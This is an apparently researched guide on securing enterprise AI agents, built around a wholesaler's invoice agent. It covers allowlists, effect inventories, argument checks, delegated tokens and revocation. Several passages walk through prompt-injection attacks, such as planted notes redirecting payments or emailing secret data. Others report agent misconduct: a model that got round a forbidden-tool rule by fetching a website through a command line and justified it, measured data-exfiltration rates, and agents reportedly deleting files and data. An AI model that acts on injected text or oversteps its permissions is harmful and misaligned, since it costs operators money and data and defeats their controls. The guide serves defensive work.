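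OpenAI calls this combination a disclosure path and recommends testing permissions together as well as individually. Clinton thinks that for many organisations the most likely threat from agents is a data leak through separate systems that someone has connected with too little oversight. Such a leak can happen without an attacker. OpenAI put models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, and recorded data exfiltration in 4.3 per cent of Astra's runs and 14.1 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Giving the models a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation lowered Sol's rate to 8.8 per cent. Astra's rate was 4.5 per cent with the policy, so the policy didn't help there.

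Requiring a clerk to approve every reply would let the clerk stop the competitors' prices from going out in one, but by then the prices are already in the agent's context, and the harness may have sent them to the company that hosts the model. The agent could also still put them in a web search, in the address of a page it opens or in a note that it recalls while writing to someone else. OpenAI makes the same point about an agent that summarises customer cases, and advises limiting both what such an agent reads and where it can send information. Limiting what the invoice agent reads means showing it only the order that matches the invoice it is processing.

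### Limiting where data can go

An outbound allowlist specifies the only destinations that the agent's environment may contact. Clinton calls it the strongest control against prompt injection. All traffic passes through a proxy, an intermediary server that the agent can't reconfigure or bypass. An attacker who controls the agent still has to get the data out, and can't receive it if every permitted destination belongs to someone the company trusts.

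A list of permitted destinations fails when the attacker can use one of them. The wholesaler has to allow email to suppliers, and the attacker may be a supplier. Anyone with an account can use a file-sharing site on the list. Traffic can also take a different route. For example, calls to connected services in Anthropic's Claude Cowork go through a separate proxy that adds the credentials, so a team also has to restrict what each service can send. When an agent handles email and uses web search results, Clinton's default is to let it draft emails but never send them without human review.

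A destination limit is even weaker if it exists only in the agent's instructions. Anthropic's monitoring caught a near-final version of Opus 5 using a command-line program to fetch a website after its approved web tool failed, although its instructions forbade this. The model's reasoning mentioned the rule and then gave a justification for working around it.

An allowlist also does little to prevent the changed bank account theft, because the bank is on the list. The theft requires only a payment instruction with the wrong account number, so no data has to leak.

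### Searching an agent's code for paths

*AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that automatically searches for paths from outside input to sensitive operations. The program parses an agent's source code into a graph whose nodes are components, such as tools and memory functions. An edge joins two nodes when one calls the other, passes it data or controls when it runs. The program marks weaknesses on the nodes, using public vulnerability reports and an AI scan of the code, and adds the agent's existing defences as constraints.

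It then starts at each point where untrusted text can enter and follows the edges until it arrives at something sensitive, such as a system command or a database query. After removing duplicates, it scores each path:

priority = 0.7 × severity of weaknesses − 0.3 × length

Both quantities are divided by the highest value among the remaining paths, so short paths through serious weaknesses come first. For each path, a language model writes a test input and builds it into a realistic task, which had up to five turns in the experiments. AgentLens runs the agent on that task with the agent's defences in place and checks whether a security violation follows.

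AgentLens found 70 paths and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities in five widely used open-source coding agents, taking about 40 minutes per agent. One path in the coding agent Aider led from a project's README file to a request to an internal network address. Aider asked the user to confirm the request, but no code checked where the address led. The simulated user had also asked Aider to fetch that address, so the README wasn't the only cause of the request. Of the 12 vulnerabilities with public identifiers, two began with the user's own request and one involved no injected text, so 44 is not a count of successful injections by outsiders.

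Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities AgentLens missed in those five agents. In a separate test on another agent, OpenClaw, it found 15 of 20 known vulnerabilities with no false alarms. Public reports of these vulnerabilities might have been in the training data of the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.6, but the model alone found none in one run and two in each of two others. Lv and colleagues caution that agents built for work other than coding may behave differently.

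A finance team that bought its agent probably can't see the code, but it can still draw a rough version of the graph by hand. The graph would start at each source in the inventory that a supplier can write to and end at payments, record changes and outgoing messages.

### Testing what the agent can reach

A path identified in a review may not exist in the running system. Lv and colleagues compared AgentLens with Agent Audit, a tool that inspects code without running it. On Langflow, a program for building agents, Agent Audit flagged dummy keys in test files as real credentials, and none of its findings proved correct. AgentLens confirmed 11 vulnerabilities in Langflow by triggering them.

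The opposite mistake is more dangerous. A team can read a settings page, conclude that the agent is isolated and never test whether it is. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that misconfigured evaluations had let its models reach real organisations.

The wholesaler can check its own agent in an afternoon, using a test copy of its systems. The administrator puts a file containing a made-up phrase in the payroll folder, and someone asks the agent to find it. The team then asks the agent to open a page on a server they control and an address inside the company network, and checks the server logs as well as the agent's reply. A model may decline a request that its account would permit, so the administrator also tries each action directly, using the agent's credentials on the machine it runs on. Next, the team tests reading and sending together by adding an instruction to a supplier's invoice that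 tells the agent to email the made-up phrase to an outside address. OpenAI notes that an update may give a read-only connector a new action or destination, so the team should repeat the tests whenever a vendor changes a connector.

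## What the agent can change

The wholesaler's agent has a tool called "supplier records". A reviewer might approve it by name, expecting it to update phone numbers, but it can also replace bank account numbers and create new suppliers. Reviewers therefore need an effect inventory, a list with a row for everything the agent can create, edit, delete, send or pay, and for every permission it can alter. Each row gives the affected resource, how to reverse the change, how long that takes, and whether one fault could destroy both the original and its backup.

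### The effect inventory

The developer starts from the tool definitions that the harness gives the model and the vendor's documentation for each function behind them. The administrator then makes each call in a test copy of the systems, using the agent's own account, reverses it and times the reversal. The wholesaler's inventory might look like this:

| Tool | Effect | How to reverse it | Time needed | Could the backup fail too? |
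|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier records | Edits a bank account number | Copy the old number from the change history | Minutes | Yes, the agent's account can clear the history |
| Supplier records | Creates a supplier | Close the record | Minutes | No backup needed |
| Payments | Sends company money | Ask the bank to recall it | Days or weeks, with no guarantee | No backup exists |
| Payments | Cancels a scheduled payment | Schedule it again | A day | Yes, if the agent has also deleted the invoice |
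| Mailbox | Sends a reply | Impossible | Not applicable | No backup exists |
| Mailbox | Deletes a message | Restore it from deleted items | Minutes | Yes, the agent can empty that folder |
| Shared folder | Changes who can open a file | Restore the old permissions | Minutes | A backup can't recall copies that people have taken |

The recovery times are counted from when somebody notices the change, so they leave out any harm done before then. A wrong bank account number might be corrected in minutes, but only after a month of payments has gone to the wrong account.

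### Backups and other ways back

A Swedish television production shows how much can depend on the last column. In October 2026, the finished edit of a season of the reality competition *The Challenge Sverige* disappeared from the server of its production company, Mastiff, weeks before the premiere. The backup had also failed. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that the raw footage survived, so editors can cut the season again. The broadcaster, TV4, moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* quotes the newspaper Aftonbladet's estimate that several hundred days of work were lost.

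Whether an AI agent deleted the edited season is disputed. Aftonbladet's unnamed sources say that Mastiff let an agent into the server and that it wiped the season. According to The Insider's Russian-language report, *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, TV4 first said it knew nothing about any AI involvement. Its programme director then denied that an agent had acted on its own and called the failed backup the main problem. Later that day, TV4 announced that its investigation blamed "the human factor" at Mastiff and not AI. According to Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*, the programme director had stopped short of ruling AI out. "The human factor" could include a person giving an agent too much access, but nobody has confirmed that this happened, and Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment. The failed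 backup, which TV4 itself acknowledged, turned the deletion into months of work, whoever caused it.

A reviewer should count a backup only after someone has restored data from it. The backup should also be stored where the agent's account can't reach it. PocketOS's backups were on the same volume that the agent deleted. The wholesaler could copy its supplier change history every night to a system that the agent can't sign in to.

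Some agent software can "rewind" a conversation to an earlier point. Shah and Kathrotia note that this does not undo file writes or messages already sent. Snapshots of the machine taken after each step that changed files did restore those files where rewinding had failed. Even then, traces of the abandoned attempt can remain on the server that runs the model. In an experiment Shah and Kathrotia cite, such traces changed a later decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the abandoned text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the server's stored state fixed every case, so the team should start the agent in a fresh session after a rollback.

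### Reach, blast radius and maximum completed effect

OpenAI's August 2026 guide offers three measures for comparing agents. The reachable surface is all the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can contact. The blast radius is the harm still possible after all enforced controls have worked. The maximum completed effect is the most serious result the agent can bring about before a person or a separate system has to make a decision.

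For the invoice agent, the reachable surface includes the mailbox, the orders, the payroll files it doesn't need, the web and every effect in the inventory. The blast radius is smaller because a person reviews each payment above £25,000. It still includes smaller payments to the wrong accounts, leaked prices, and false bank details that would keep diverting money after someone switched the agent off.

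The £25,000 limit applies to each payment separately, and nobody decides whether smaller payments go ahead, so the agent could schedule payments of £24,000 until the company's account was empty. The maximum completed effect is therefore the account's whole balance, not the £25,000 that the finance team might write down.

Suppose the accounting system now holds any payment to a new or recently changed bank account until a clerk confirms the number. The reachable surface stays the same, since the agent can still edit the records and schedule the payments. But the worst it can do with the money is overpay suppliers the company already knows, who would probably return the excess. The worst remaining outcome may be that the agent sends one supplier a reply containing all its competitors' prices. That was possible before the change too, but losing money was the bigger risk.

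### Estimating the exposure

A team can roughly estimate what a fault would cost from how fast the agent works and how slowly people react:

completed actions = action rate × (detection time + stopping time)

exposure = completed actions × loss per action

An enforced limit, a restriction that a system outside the model applies whatever the model decides, caps the result.

Suppose the invoice agent makes 30 payments per working day, averaging £2,000, and a fault sends all of them to the wrong accounts. Someone notices after three working days, and stopping the payments takes another. By then the agent has made 120 payments, and the company has lost £240,000 if it recovers nothing.

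| Change | Payments completed | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 × (3 + 1) = 120 | £240,000 |
| Cap payments at £40,000 a day | 20 × (3 + 1) = 80 | £160,000 |
| Hold each payment for two days | 30 × (3 + 1 − 2) = 60 | £120,000 |
| Detect the fault in half a day | 30 × (0.5 + 1) = 45 | £90,000 |
| Hold payments and detect the fault in half a day | 0 | £0 |

The agent pays £60,000 on an ordinary day, so a daily cap of £40,000 would delay a third of the genuine payments. A £60,000 cap would let normal work through but do nothing about this fault. It would help if a loop made the agent pay 300 invoices a day, because it would limit the four-day loss to £240,000 instead of £2.4 million.

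The hold helps only if someone can spot a bad payment while it waits. If the first sign of trouble is a supplier asking where the money is, the hold delays that call by as much as it delays the payment, and the company still loses the full £240,000. A daily check of each payee's account number against the one used last time would alert the company to changes while the payments are still in the queue. With both the hold and the daily check, the team can stop the payments after a day and a half, before any have left.

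Stopping an agent takes longer than people expect. OpenAI warns that ending an agent's task may leave valid access tokens with other services, and that revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way. At the wholesaler, neither step would cancel payments already in the accounting system's queue, and they would still go out at six. A team should time a practice stop before it puts a stopping time in the formula.

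The estimate is crude. Payments leave in one batch each evening, so "45 payments" means 30 or 60. It also assumes that losses build up gradually, which isn't true of an agent that can delete a database with one call. Some agents work too fast for anyone to intervene. TechRadar mentions a coding agent that deleted nearly 50,000 files in 103 seconds. A supervisor who stopped it after a minute would still have lost about 28,000 files. Only a limit on the rate of deletion, or on deletion itself, would have made much difference.

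### Removing actions and checking arguments

The simplest limit is to remove an action from the agent's tool list. If the invoice agent can't create suppliers, nobody has to check which suppliers it creates. This fails when the agent can get the same result another way, such as through a command line or a general-purpose tool for calling the accounting system. It also doesn't limit how the agent uses its remaining tools.

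The next level is a check on the arguments of each call, which are the values the agent supplies, such as the account number and the amount. Common agent software leaves this check to whoever builds the agent. For *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) read the public code of two agent frameworks, LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, and of the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. He traced what happens between the model proposing a call and the software running it. All three control which tools the model can use, but by default none checks a call's values against a policy and blocks the call if they violate it.

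The frameworks check the form of a call, for example that an amount is a number, but a thief's account number would pass such a check. Stripe's toolkit also lets a developer restrict the permitted actions and the key used for them. Within those restrictions, it passes on whatever amount or customer the model supplies.

To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic wrote a fixed model output with a call to change a mock merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain ran it. He then sent the same call through ScopeGate, a checking program he had written, which blocked it because the attacker's account wasn't on a list of verified accounts.

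His finding is about defaults, so developers can still add a check or an approval step. He works alone, and the audit supports the case for his own program. He examined specific versions of the code and didn't test a live service, so later versions may differ and Stripe's servers may apply checks he couldn't see. Shah and Kathrotia cite the audit as a sign that frameworks lag behind the controls researchers have proposed.

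ScopeGate first checks that the tool is on the operator's list, then that any restricted argument has an approved value. A payment must then be a finite number between zero and a ceiling. Where the operator requires it, the call must also carry an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a payment system recognise a repeated request. ScopeGate denies any call that fails a check or causes an error in one. An early version allowed a payment of "NaN", a value that programs use for an undefined number, because NaN is never greater than a ceiling. After Mellafe Zuvic fixed this, ScopeGate blocked all 48 attempted bypasses. It also blocked all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that had access to ScopeGate's reasons for refusing its earlier calls.

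These checks are only as reliable as the list of approved values. Mellafe Zuvic insists that nothing on it may come from a model, even indirectly. The wholesaler's supplier records can't serve as the list of approved accounts, because the agent copies changes into them from emails. A check against those records would approve the thief's account number, so the clerks need to keep a separate list that the agent can't edit. A ceiling on each payment can also let a theft through, because all three payments in the imagined £41,600 failure were below £25,000.

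### MetaPermit

A fixed list works well for payees, because a company knows most of them in advance. It works less well for an assistant with open-ended tasks, since nobody can list every address it may need to write to. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) proposes having a language model describe each proposed call while fixed rules decide whether to allow it.

In one example, Alice asks her agent to refund Bob $1,500. The agent reads her transactions, one of which contains a planted note telling it to send the money to Eve. Before the transfer runs, a model answers five multiple-choice questions about whether the user wants any action, whether the goal is clear, whether the action is risky, whether the tool serves the goal, and whether the arguments fit the request. The first two answers are meant to depend only on the user's own words. For the transfer to Eve, the model answers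 that the tool fits but the recipient doesn't. A rule denies any call whose arguments don't fit, so the transfer is blocked. The agent receives the reason and can try again with Bob's account.

Ma and colleagues ran 7,545 attack cases on each model, covering office, banking, travel, shopping and coding work. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 26.49 per cent to zero with Qwen3-235B, and from 9.01 to 1.50 per cent with the much smaller Qwen3-8B. With MiniMax-M2.7, it fell from 2.85 to 0.08 per cent, or six cases. In all six, the attacker's text appeared only in the model's written reasoning, where the model rejected it. The team also gave the checker 95 malicious calls directly, along with text that revealed the rules and included instructions on how to answer, and it blocked all of them.

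This protection reduced the share of tasks that agents finished while under attack, from about 62 to 50 per cent with Qwen3-235B and from about 63 to 54 per cent with MiniMax-M2.7. The drop was modest in banking, at 6 to 8 percentage points, but in open-ended shopping tasks Qwen3-235B's completion rate fell from 45 to 9 per cent, which few companies would accept. Two competing defences did worse overall, though both require the model to write plans in a particular format, which these models often failed to do.

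MetaPermit also needs an extra model run for each new call, and its verdicts vary. In a test of 50 queries, each submitted 20 times, it gave the same verdict every time for only 42 per cent of them, compared with 32 per cent for a model asked simply to allow or deny.

The invoice agent would be difficult for MetaPermit. Alice named Bob, but the finance department only says "pay the invoices", so every account number comes from something the agent reads. MetaPermit instructs its model to reject values that appear only in outside content unless the task needs them. Paying an invoice needs an account number, so the model would have to judge whether the one it found looked right. OpenAI advises against relying on a model's judgement alone to prevent effects that must never happen automatically. The wholesaler could reasonably use MetaPermit for replies to suppliers and keep a fixed list for payments.

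### Limits outside the agent

A rule in the affected system, such as a hold in the accounting software or a protected branch in a code repository, applies wherever the request comes from, including a forgotten script or a second agent. OpenAI recommends putting controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. In its example, a coding agent can propose a bug fix but can't merge it into the main code, so a malicious instruction in the repository may waste the agent's time without reaching production. However, the system can check a request only against the data it records. Accounting software can compare an invoice with an order but can't detect that the invoice is a resent copy with a new number.

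Delaying an agent's actions gives people and automatic checks a chance to catch harmful ones before they take effect. Shah and Kathrotia cite a system that held an agent's external actions in a staging area and checked them before release, which reduced irreversible mistakes. A delay wouldn't suit an agent that has to respond to an outage in seconds.

Making changes reversible interferes least with the agent's work. Railway did this when it extended its undo period to deletions made through its API. An undo period only helps if someone notices the mistake before it ends, and it can't recall a sent message or a leaked price, so effects like these need one of the earlier limits.

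### When permitted steps add up

An agent can pass every check and still do something nobody authorised. For example, if its attempt to pay a £40,000 invoice is rejected for being over the limit, it might make two payments of £20,000 instead. Each payment is permitted, but together they avoid the review that the limit was meant to trigger.

An agent can also repeat an action that was approved only once. Shah and Kathrotia describe agents that retry a step or resume after a crash and receive a new single-use token for an action that someone has already approved. Each token works only once, but with several tokens the agent may make the same payment several times. To prevent this, the system that issues the tokens must keep a permanent count of how often each approval has been used.

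MetaPermit's and ScopeGate's rules check one call at a time and don't keep a running total. The wholesaler needs rules that cover several calls, such as a limit on each supplier's daily total, or a ban on the same account changing a supplier's bank details and paying that supplier. To find the dangerous combinations, the team can go through the effect inventory in pairs and ask what the second effect could do with the result of the first. Seven effects make 42 ordered pairs, and the clerks could dismiss most of them in a few minutes. The team then tries the remaining pairs in the test system.

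The inventory also goes out of date when a vendor updates a tool. OpenAI recommends blocking any newly added action until its owner has reviewed it. The harness can do this by saving the approved tool definitions and refusing to load any that have changed. A list of approved tool names would miss a new option on an existing tool, such as a "pay now" option in the accounting vendor's payment tool that skips the six o'clock batch. ScopeGate's published algorithm would allow a call using that option because it checks only the arguments that the operator has restricted. The check should also reject any argument that nobody has approved.

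## Whose credentials the agent uses

The wholesaler's accounting system accepts or refuses a request based on the account that sends it. The invoice agent still signs in with the account from its trial. Suppose the administrator discovers that the purchasing team's agent and a monthly reporting script use the same account. When that account sends a payment request, the system can check whether the account may make payments, but it can't identify which of the three programs sent the request or who wanted the payment made.

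A company can give an agent access in four main ways. It can lend the agent a person's login, let it share a service account (an identity that belongs to software rather than a person), or create an identity for that agent alone. It can also give the agent delegated authority, which is permission to act on behalf of a named person or organisation within stated limits.

| Arrangement | What the agent can reach | Identity attached to the request | Who answers for a wrong payment |
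|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk's own login | Everything the clerk can | The clerk | The clerk, even for payments she never saw |
| A shared service account | Everything that any program on the account has needed | The account | Nobody in particular |
| A dedicated agent identity | Whatever its owner has allowed | The agent | The agent's owner |
| Delegated authority | Only what the clerk's permissions and the task both allow | The clerk and the agent | The clerk for the request, the owner for how the agent carried it out |

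The easiest way to give an agent access is to lend it a person's login. People now commonly give agents their personal and work credentials, according to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The post draws on public comments and talks with industry but gives no count, so how widespread the practice is remains unknown. An agent with a clerk's login can impersonate her, and the company can no longer prove which payments she made herself.

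### Where Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft differ

Clinton places Anthropic's agents on a spectrum. One end is an agent with a service account that does a single job and has no person's identity attached, like the company's incident-response agent. The other end is an agent run by an employee at her keyboard, who is as accountable for what it does as for anything else done under her login. He thinks accountability becomes ambiguous in between, when an agent uses someone's identity in systems that the person isn't watching.

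OpenAI wants every agent to have an identity distinct from any employee's, even when it works for one, so that the company can observe and limit the agent separately. Microsoft, which sells identity-management software, recommends a dedicated identity with a named owner and a written purpose. It warns that sharing a secret among several agents removes accountability and makes revoking it slow and incomplete.

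All three companies want narrow permissions and an identity that someone can switch off. They differ over whether an agent should use an employee's credentials while she is at her keyboard. Clinton accepts this because she is there to answer for the agent, while OpenAI's advice would give the agent its own identity even then. Clinton also wants logs to distinguish an agent's actions from a user's, which narrows the disagreement. But it may become less clear whether the employee is present. Clinton puts Claude Cowork at the keyboard end and notes that it increasingly runs in the cloud, where a task could continue after she has closed her laptop.

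OpenAI proposes handling the ambiguous cases in the middle with a credential that identifies both the person and the agent. This would show whose request the agent was working on. It wouldn't show that the person knew about a particular payment or would have approved it, so it doesn't resolve Clinton's worry.

OpenAI and Microsoft also define an agent's identity differently. OpenAI builds it from several parts, including the software, the running instance and the task. Microsoft gives the agent one stable identity that a company can manage over time, and sets time limits on its permissions. Either approach would suit the wholesaler if access granted for Thursday's invoices expires that day.

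### The confused deputy

A program that acts for other people can cause harm when it has more authority than they do. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics and stored them in a system directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write any file there.

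The directory also held the company's billing file. One user learned the file's name and told the compiler to write its debugging output there. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the bills because the compiler had permission to write to that directory.

Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the permissions of the user who ran it and its own permission over the directory. The compiler needed its own permission only for the statistics, but it had no way to specify which authority the operating system should apply to each file.

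The invoice agent is in the same position when it uses the shared account. Suppose a purchasing assistant is allowed to update suppliers' phone numbers but not their bank accounts. He forwards a supplier's email to the agent and asks it to update the record. The email contains a new bank account number, so the agent submits that change. The accounting system accepts it because the shared account has permission to edit bank details. The assistant has changed a bank account without permission, possibly without noticing. A supplier with no login could get the same result by emailing the agent directly.

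Hardy didn't want to fix the problem by checking for forbidden names, because the billing file wasn't the only sensitive file in the directory, somebody might have a legitimate reason to write there, and the list of names would need updating whenever a new file appeared. Tymshare instead added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and authorise its use. A user who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability for a single output file, but couldn't give it one for the billing file without already having one.

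He also points out that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when Tymshare gave it the extra permission. Similarly, the invoice agent's instruction to "keep supplier records current" may have been harmless during the trial, if its account could only read those records at the time. A team that adds a permission to an agent's account should therefore recheck the agent's existing tasks as well as the new one.

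### Access as an overlap

Delegation deals with the assistant's request by checking his permissions as well as the agent's. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, sets out a design from the network company Cloudflare in which someone approves a template for each kind of task in advance. When a task starts, the agent gets only what all the parties' permissions have in common:

effective access = user's permissions ∩ task template ∩ agent's permissions

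The symbol ∩ means the overlap. The affected system can narrow the result further with its own rules. For a clerk who asks the invoice agent to pay the week's invoices, it might work out like this:

| Action | Clerk | Task template | Agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule a payment below £25,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Edit a supplier's phone number | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
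| Edit a supplier's bank account | No | No | Yes | Refused |
| Read payroll | No | Yes, by mistake | Yes | Refused |

The payroll row shows the benefit of several independent lists, since a mistake in two of them did no harm. But the lists protect less when the person asking has broad permissions. If the finance director starts the same task, his permissions would probably include both payroll and bank details. A false email still could not change an account number, because the template excludes it, but the agent could now open the payroll files.

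So delegation also needs narrow templates. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST takes a similar view. To prevent confused deputy problems, it calls for delegation, minimal permissions, deterministic access decisions and a separation between what an agent may do and what it decides to try.

### One delegated request, step by step

OAuth 2.0 is a common standard for giving one program limited access to another without handing over a password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines an extension that lets a program trade one token for another. OpenAI's guide describes a similar exchange that starts from a task token. Together, the two exchanges would handle the clerk's request as follows.

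1. The clerk signs in through the company's single sign-on and asks the agent to pay this week's invoices from the packaging supplier.
2. The company's authorisation server, which issues its tokens, creates a task token. This identifies the clerk, the permitted task and an expiry time. A field called "may_act" identifies the invoice agent as the party that may act for her.
3. To schedule a payment, the harness sends the server two tokens. The task token serves as the "subject token", which represents the person behind the request. The agent's own credential serves as the "actor token". The harness also states where it wants to use the new token (the accounting system) and for what (scheduling payments).
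4. The server validates both tokens, checks the agent against "may_act" and applies the company's policy. It then issues a token that works only at the accounting system and expires in five minutes. The clerk is the token's subject, and a field called "act" identifies the agent.
5. The accounting system checks the token's signature, destination, expiry and scope. It confirms that the clerk may schedule payments and that this agent may do so for her. Then it applies its own rules on amounts and payees.

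RFC 8693 defines the exchange but leaves the policy to whoever runs the server. The server could ignore the overlap and issue a token with every permission the clerk has. The standard also permits a token that doesn't identify the agent. If the harness sends no actor token, the result is what Jones and colleagues call impersonation, and the accounting system receives a token that looks as if the clerk were acting herself. A reviewer who hears that a product "supports token exchange" should therefore decode one of its tokens and look for the "act" field.

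Combining requests can also widen access, because a token with two scopes and two destinations grants both scopes at both destinations. If the harness requests one token with "read" and "write" scopes for the mailbox and the accounting system, the token allows reading and writing in both, even if the task only requires reading one and writing to the other. Requesting a separate token for each system avoids this.

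Access is harder to control when agents work in a chain. If the purchasing team's agent passes a job to the invoice agent, the token can list both, one nested inside the other. But Jones and colleagues require the accounting system to treat earlier agents as information only and ignore them when deciding on access. It therefore can't refuse a payment on the grounds that an unfamiliar agent started the chain. The authorisation server would have to check for that before issuing the token.

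None of this verifies the account number on the invoice. Another standard, DPoP, ties a token to a secret key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. Silverlock notes that DPoP's proof covers the type of request and the address it goes to, but not the contents, which in a payment request may well include the payee's details. So the wholesaler still needs its separate list of approved payees.

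The sequence also works only if a clerk is there to sign in. The invoice agent usually starts work when an email arrives, sometimes at night. Storing a clerk's login for the agent to use then would put her name on payments made while she was off work. For this work the agent should use its own identity, under a template that the finance manager has approved. Delegation is better reserved for requests that a clerk makes herself.

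### How far the standards have got

A company can use token exchange today, but no finished standard covers agent identity as a whole. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues proposed a NIST project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents (*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*). They took comments until 2 April and received more than 600 responses.

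On 27 October, NIST published ten design tenets based on those responses. As Biometric Update summarises them, each agent should have its own accountable identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet every tenet. Demonstrations and a practice guide with worked examples are still to come. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists its status as "Soliciting Comments". (NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity centre, and "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies now have to use for AI.)

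The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, has approved RFC 8693 as a Proposed Standard. Newer work on agents is at an earlier stage. McGuinness (2026) argues in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications offer no consistent way, across different kinds of token, to represent an agent acting for someone. His proposal is an individual draft that expires on 1 November 2026. OpenAI cites another individual draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, but cautions that it is a work in progress and not an IETF standard. Silverlock says the same of AAuth, a draft protocol for identifying agents to the systems they use.

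So two products that support delegation may still be unable to interpret each other's tokens. The wholesaler should test the agent's token with its own accounting system before relying on the token to identify the agent.

### Listing the credentials

A credential inventory covers every credential the agent holds and every one it could find in places it can read. PocketOS's agent used a token that nobody had given it for the job, so a list of only issued credentials would be incomplete. NIST says people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs. The developer starts the inventory with the harness's settings and connected services. Someone then signs in as the agent, on the machine where it runs, and searches the files, mailboxes and saved notes it can open.

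The search should also cover saved conversations. Some agent software lets an agent ask the user for more information during a task, and NIST warns that this feature can be used to request a password. A clerk who answered such a request may have left her bank login in a transcript that the agent can still read.

The wholesaler's inventory might contain these entries:

| Credential and location | Scope as tested | Issuer | Expiry | Owner | What else uses it |
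|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial account password, in the harness settings | Pays, edits bank details, reads payroll | Accounting system | None | A developer who has left | The purchasing agent and the reporting script |
| Mailbox token, held by the email connector | Reads, sends and deletes | Email provider | Renews itself | An accounts clerk | Nothing found |
| Purchasing software key, in an old log | Creates and approves orders | Purchasing software | None | Unknown | The purchasing agent |
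| Clerk's bank login, in a saved conversation | Not tested, changed the same day | Bank | None | The clerk | The clerk |

The scope column should record what happened when someone tried the credential in a test copy of the system, including on actions it shouldn't permit. Nobody should test a delete permission by deleting live records, so if a key's system has no test copy, the administrator can try harmless reads and ask the issuer about the other permissions, marking the issuer's answers as unconfirmed.

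She can find out what else uses a credential by checking the issuer's record of recent sign-ins and asking the other teams, though either method can miss a script that rarely runs. Sharing a credential can slow the company's response in an emergency. Changing the trial account's password would stop the invoice agent, but it would also break the monthly report and the purchasing agent, and an administrator who knows that may hesitate. If each program had its own identity, the administrator could cut off one without disrupting the others.

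The inventory also shows where permissions have slowly grown. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad role for reading, later wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, and grants more access than intended because redesigning the role would take time. Temporary access also becomes permanent if it has no expiry date. The administrator can ask the owner why the invoice agent has each permission it hasn't used in a few months. Silverlock advises some care, because an unused permission may exist for a rare recovery.

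### Keeping secrets out of the agent's environment

A credential broker is a service that holds secrets for an agent. The agent's environment sends a request without the real password or token. The broker, which runs somewhere the agent can't reach, checks the request, adds the credential and passes it on. Clinton's rule at Anthropic is that the environment where an agent runs "should never hold a credential worth stealing". Claude Cowork's proxy is a broker that keeps the tokens for connected services out of the temporary, isolated environment where remote sessions run.

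This defeats an injected instruction to print the agent's keys, because the agent has none. It also keeps secrets out of conversation logs and the text sent to the company that hosts the model. It doesn't stop the agent from misusing a credential through the broker. For example, the broker would still attach a valid token to a request to pay a thief.

A broker can also become a confused deputy. It may hold tokens for every clerk in the department and has to choose one for each request. If it relies on a name the agent supplies, a false email could lead the agent to ask for the finance director's access. The broker should take the user's identity from the signed task token, which the agent can't alter. The wholesaler can test this by starting a task as a junior clerk and having the agent request something only the director may see.

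Brokers help less when an agent runs on an employee's own computer. The agent may be able to open the same files as the employee, including any that contain old keys, and those files remain after the agent's official credentials move to a broker. NIST suggests running local agents in a tightly controlled container, which limits what they can reach. The team should still search the computer for old keys and delete any it finds.

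### Stopping the agent and revoking its access

Stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate steps, and a token that the issuer has already handed out can outlive both.

Suppose the accounting system accepts tokens that last an hour. At 10:00 the invoice agent gets one and passes it to a payment service. At 10:05 someone spots a wrong account number and stops the agent. At 10:06 the administrator disables the agent's identity, so the authorisation server won't issue it any more tokens. If the accounting system checks only a token's signature and expiry time, the payment service can still use the token it has until 11:00.

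RFC 8693, by Jones and colleagues, doesn't close this gap because it describes an exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. A company can choose to pass revocations on, but the protocol doesn't do so by default. Cancelling the clerk's task token at 10:06 might therefore not cancel the accounting token obtained with it.

Shorter token lifetimes reduce the problem. If tokens lasted five minutes, the one issued at 10:00 would have expired by 10:05. The harness then has to request new tokens more often, and the agent stops working if the authorisation server goes down. The accounting system could instead check each token with the server before accepting it. Revocation would then take effect at the next request, but every call would need this extra check.

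In an emergency, the wholesaler should first block new tokens so that the agent can't replace those that are revoked. The wholesaler then ends the agent's tasks and sessions, revokes the outstanding tokens at each system that accepts them, and cancels any payments in the six o'clock queue. Some products combine several of these steps. Clinton says that one switch in Claude Cowork disconnects every user's connected services at once, including in active sessions, and that administrators can also cut off a single group or disable writing through one service. Such a switch covers only connections the product manages, so a key in a file on someone's laptop would still work.

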